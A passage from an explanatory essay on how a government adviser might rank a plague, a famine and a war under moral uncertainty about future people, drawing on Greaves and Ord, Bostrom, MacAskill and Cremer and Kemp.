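| Living citizens only | Future citizens who count fully | Plague replaces war | 50 million |
| Everyone alive today | Probability of the plague | Plague replaces famine | 0.125% |
| Everyone alive today and 10¹⁶ future people | Chance that humanity never recovers from the famine | Famine replaces plague | 1 in 200 |

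The national ranking changes easily. A government that gives a foreigner's death at least a fortieth of the weight of a citizen's must rank the famine first. If it counts only citizens, but includes those born over the next generation or slightly longer, it must rank the plague first.

The last two rows are about facts. The famine is 200 times as likely as the plague, so on the total view it ranks higher if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects if it happens. The plague's probability is also open to doubt. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, most of the risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the estimate for the plague is seriously flawed, and the probability in that case is 10%, the plague's overall probability is about 0.15%. That gives 12 million expected deaths and ranks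 the plague first even if only living people count.

A total utilitarian might also rank the famine first. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century and a billion people are alive at a time, Thorstad's model gives an expected five billion future lives, too few to rank the plague above either of the other hazards. At today's birth rate, the model gives 65 billion, and the plague ranks first.

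### Following the likeliest theory

The adviser may be unsure whether future people count fully. This is *moral uncertainty*, uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct rather than about facts. Some philosophers say that people in her position should act on whichever theory is true, but this doesn't help her, because she doesn't know which one is.

She could instead follow the theory she thinks is most likely. Greaves and Ord reject this rule, which philosophers call "My Favourite Theory", in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). If she has only 10% confidence in her favourite theory, the rule may require her to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another. It also gives her no reason to find out what the other theories recommend.

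The ranking this rule produces also depends on how she divides up theories. Suppose she has 40% confidence that only living people count and 20% in each of three versions of the total view, which differ slightly in how they measure well-being. If she treats the versions as separate theories, her favourite is the one that counts only living people, so she ranks the famine first. If she treats them as one theory, it has 60% of her confidence and she ranks the plague first, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

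### Averaging over theories

The most widely discussed alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a theory is the overall strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. The adviser multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on a theory by her confidence in that theory, adds up the results across theories and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this rule when theories can be compared. Greaves and Ord apply it to theories about how good outcomes are.

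Suppose the adviser has confidence *c* in the total view and 1 − *c* in the view that only living people count, and that saving a living person is worth the same on both. The plague's expected loss is then 4 million + *c* × 5 trillion lives, which exceeds the famine's 10 million when *c* is more than 1.2 in a million. This threshold equals the critical weight for each future life found earlier, because a small chance that future lives count fully affects the sum in the same way as certainty that they count a little.

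In a similar case, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century, and that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. On the total view, it saves an expected 700 million lives, so the net gain is 99 times the sacrifice. The total view therefore prevails if the adviser's confidence in it is more than about 1% of her confidence in a view that counts only existing people.

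Under the total view, the amount at stake grows without limit as the number of possible future people grows. Under the average, variable-value and person-affecting views, an option that risks extinction can be better by only a limited amount, however large that number is. If the future is large enough, any confidence in the total view, however slight, therefore determines which option ranks higher. This effect is called "overpowering".

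The view that prevails may be a critical-level view, which subtracts a threshold from each life's well-being. Greaves and Ord show that confidence in several such views works like confidence in a single view whose threshold is their average, weighted by confidence. Suppose each future life would have a well-being of 10, and the adviser has 40% confidence in the total view, whose threshold is zero, and 10% in a view with a threshold of 60. The combined threshold is 12, so every future life counts against survival and the rule treats the plague as an enormous benefit. Averaging over theories gives large populations great weight, but not necessarily in favour of survival.

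### Theories without a common unit

The figure of 1.2 in a million depends on the shared unit. The unit is reasonable for these two views because they agree about the value of helping a living person and disagree only about who else counts. Other theories have less in common. Greaves and Ord compare 4 people who each have a well-being of 50 with 16 people who each have 25. The larger group has a higher total, 400 against 200, but a lower average.

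Someone equally confident in the total and average views might subtract 25 from 200 and conclude that the larger group is better. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million would reverse that conclusion without changing the view's rankings or ratios. Sceptics infer that theories cannot be compared in this way. If they are right, the adviser cannot average over them.

Some philosophers try to give theories equal influence by rescaling them so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under each. Suppose the government can eliminate one of the three hazards. If only living people count, eliminating the famine scores 1 and eliminating the plague scores 0. On the total view, eliminating the plague scores 1 and eliminating the famine scores almost 0. The plague then ranks first only if the adviser's confidence in the total view is above 50%, which is more than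 400,000 times the earlier figure.

This method's result also depends on which options are listed. If the adviser adds the option of doing nothing, which is worse than the other three on both theories, the switching point falls from 50% to 37.5%. Rescaling over every possible option would avoid this, but it is hard to say what counts as a possible option. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses *variance voting*, which gives theories equal influence by rescaling their values to have the same variance. For the original three options, this gives a switching point of about 53%.

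A shared unit seems better for these two theories because it reflects what they have in common. But the adviser should state the unit when she reports 1.2 in a million, because under other serious methods she would need to be about as confident in the total view as in its rival.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom suggested another approach in 2009, based on work with Toby Ord. In a *moral parliament*, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to the decision maker's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote. To stop the largest group from winning everything, they bargain as if each option's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes.

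Suppose 70 delegates count only living people, 30 hold the total view, and the parliament has ten equal grants to award. The 30 care about little except the plague, while the 70 value each additional grant for the famine less than the one before. The 30 might therefore support the majority on everything else in return for two or three grants for the plague.

At a confidence of 1.2 in a million, the total view would not get one delegate unless the parliament had more than 800,000 members. Enormous stakes make its delegates eager to bargain but give them no extra votes. The adviser can also treat three versions of the total view as one theory or three without changing the result, if their delegates vote together.

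The result depends on bargaining rules that the competing ethical theories don't provide. A parliament is also better at dividing a budget than at ranking hazards. The two or three grants for the plague reflect a deal, so the minister can't infer from them how serious the plague is.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Averaging over theories can make a decision depend on a theory that the adviser considers almost certainly false. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, and it also arises from uncertainty about facts. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a story that Greaves and Ord adapt from Bostrom, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use secret powers to provide any finite reward in return. If the victim gives the promise any chance of being true, some finite reward would be large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Greaves and Ord agree that handing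 it over seems wrong. But ignoring every small chance would also be a mistake, since people sensibly insure their homes against unlikely fires.

They think extinction is closer to the insurance case. Every theory about future populations has implausible consequences, so they think an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% confidence in the total view or something close to it. At 1% confidence, the plague's expected loss is 50 billion lives, or 5,000 times the famine's.

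The comparison with insurance weakens once other uncertainties are included. Suppose the chance that humanity has 10¹⁶ lives ahead of it is also 1%, and a programme would cut the plague's probability by a tenth. There is then a 1 in 200 million chance that the total view is right, the future is this large and the programme saves it. On average the programme still saves 50 million lives, while cutting the famine's probability by a tenth saves 1 million. Someone can reasonably have 1% confidence in the total view and still object to basing a budget on a chance of 1 in 200 million.

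Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, suggest using a threshold of probability or plausibility to keep resources away from highly improbable dangers. But the adviser can get around a probability threshold by splitting one danger into several. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a plague with a probability of 1 in 2,000 counts. But if ten laboratories each contribute a tenth of that risk and she lists them separately, each falls below the threshold, though the total danger is the same. To avoid this, she would have to apply the threshold to the whole danger and explain why the ten belong together.

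The total view implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any population of very happy people, however large, a sufficiently large population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Greaves and Ord also consider the troubling result that averaging over theories leads anyone with even slight confidence in the total view to nearly the same conclusion. They see this as a reason to modify the averaging rule for extreme cases, as with Pascal's Mugging, but not for choices about extinction. They accept that someone could reasonably reject the rule altogether because it lets one theory overpower the others, but that person would need another way to decide.

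### Keeping options open

Bostrom also argues that the difficulty of these questions is a reason to prevent existential catastrophe. If we might be badly mistaken about what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out and act on what we learn. He imagines a completely reliable genie that will grant humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, we might choose a future that looked ideal but was dismally flawed. Unlike the famine and the war, the plague would leave no one who could go on thinking about the question.

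This argument may persuade some pessimists. Suppose the adviser thinks the future is twice as likely to be bad as good, and that the bad future would be as bad as the good one would be good. If nobody could change course, extinction would be better. But if later people would recognise a bad future and stop it more than half the time, survival would be better in expectation. Bostrom suggests that humanity might ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case long deliberation unexpectedly showed that to be best.

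Later people would need to be wise and powerful enough to make such corrections. Bostrom therefore argues that humanity should also aim for better judgement, better coordination and uncorrupted values. If a permanent dictatorship were the most likely future, humanity's survival would keep few options open.

Ord has proposed first reducing existential risk to a low level and then holding a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would discuss what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without deciding what that potential is, and that reaching safety would itself require choosing between conflicting values. For example, people who hope to overcome human biological limits see danger in slowing technology down, while others see danger in speeding it up. But Cremer and Kemp accept that most people could agree to avoid extinction, so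 their objection applies more strongly to other existential risks than to extinction risks such as a plague.

Keeping options open is a reason to rank the plague higher than its death toll alone would place it. How much higher depends on how much the options could be worth, which differs between the theories. Someone certain that only living people count would find little value in options that only distant descendants could use.

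### Who may choose the standard

All these methods let the adviser decide how confident to be in each theory. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that a small group of experts should not make such choices for everyone else. They criticise what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines total utilitarianism with the ideas that humanity should explore ways of life beyond present human biology and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They present Bostrom's papers as the clearest statement of this approach.

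Cremer and Kemp say few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are presumably a small part of that group. Much of the research takes place at a few elite universities with money from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp worry that one unusual set of values may determine which risks everybody has to bear, though they acknowledge that none of this shows the views are false. They also note that methods for handling moral uncertainty tend to favour the total view when the assumed future population is very large, as the plague calculation illustrates.

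One recommendation is to submit proposed policies to assemblies of citizens who deliberate before deciding. One reason is that citizens would bear the risks. Another is evidence that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than more uniform groups whose members are individually better at solving them. Diversity could therefore help an assembly estimate whether humanity would recover from a famine. The evidence gives less reason to think that an assembly would give future people the right weight, because there is no agreed answer against which to check its accuracy.

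Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to block extreme measures, since few would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future. This protection can matter in emergencies. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. An adviser who ranks the plague first should therefore consider what a government might use that ranking to justify.

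Voting without much deliberation can produce a poor ranking. Suppose the famine threatens only one region and would kill all 100 million people who live there. They face a 10% risk of death from the famine, while everyone in the world faces a 0.1% risk from the war and a 0.05% risk from the plague. If all 8 billion people voted for the danger that most threatened themselves, the war would beat the famine by 79 votes to 1. Cremer and Kemp's definition of democracy includes deliberation as well as voting, and here the region's safety would depend on how well the deliberation worked.

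Cremer announced the paper in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, where she wrote that some senior researchers had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several people who made funding decisions replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. One commenter objected that the paper covered too much, asserted claims instead of arguing for them and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions.

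That last objection is the most important one for ranking risks. Future people can't vote, so somebody would have to represent them. If 10¹⁶ future people had one vote each, they would outvote the living by more than a million to one. With no votes, they would depend entirely on the goodwill of living people. The assembly's designers have to choose something between these extremes, so they must decide before it meets how much future people count.

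One could also reply that a research field need not represent the whole population. Most public spending already serves living people, so a few researchers who focus on future people may correct an imbalance. This is a good defence of the research, but it is weaker when the researchers advise governments, as Cremer and Kemp say they increasingly do, because their standard can then affect people who reject it.

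Bostrom thinks that most of the world's people would probably come to favour reducing existential risk if they deliberated reasonably, even if hypothetical future people had no say. Some evidence supports this. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, more people found extinction uniquely bad after a reminder about long-term consequences. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action. But people can favour work on the plague and still think the famine more urgent, so this evidence doesn't show which they would rank first. Predicting what people would decide also doesn't give a government their consent.

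Whether a standard is correct and whether a government has the authority to use it are separate questions. A philosopher can still believe the total view after losing a vote, and a minister may have to follow a vote he thinks is mistaken. The adviser can help both by showing what follows from each standard and leaving the choice to whoever is accountable for it.

### Reporting the ranking

In a paper reprinted in 2024, Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to acknowledge the moral and empirical assumptions in their risk analyses. An adviser can do this in three steps.

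1. **State the standard.** The report should say who counts, as of what date and in what unit, and give any discount rate. It should also say what counts as survival. Mogensen asks whether humanity would have died out if only software copies of human minds remained. He also notes that an engineered pandemic would probably spare most other species, so a report on the plague should say whether animals count.
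2. **Show the rival rankings.** The adviser cannot include every theory, but she should include those that change which hazard comes first and that serious writers or the people affected hold. The probabilities should stay the same in every ranking, so that readers can see what the standard alone changes.
3. **Give the switching points.** Those that depend on facts belong in a separate list from those that depend on ethics, so that the minister can see which of them more research could settle.

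Some switching points lie well outside the range of values that readers are likely to dispute. If the minister accepts that a foreigner counts for at least a tenth as much as a citizen, the adviser can say that the famine outranks the war, because the order changes only when that weight falls to 1/41. For time preference, the critical rate is 1.1% or 2.2% depending on the unit, and economists disagree over rates in that range. The adviser should therefore tell the minister that the order of the famine and the plague is unsettled, and look for measures that are worth their cost whichever risk ranks higher.
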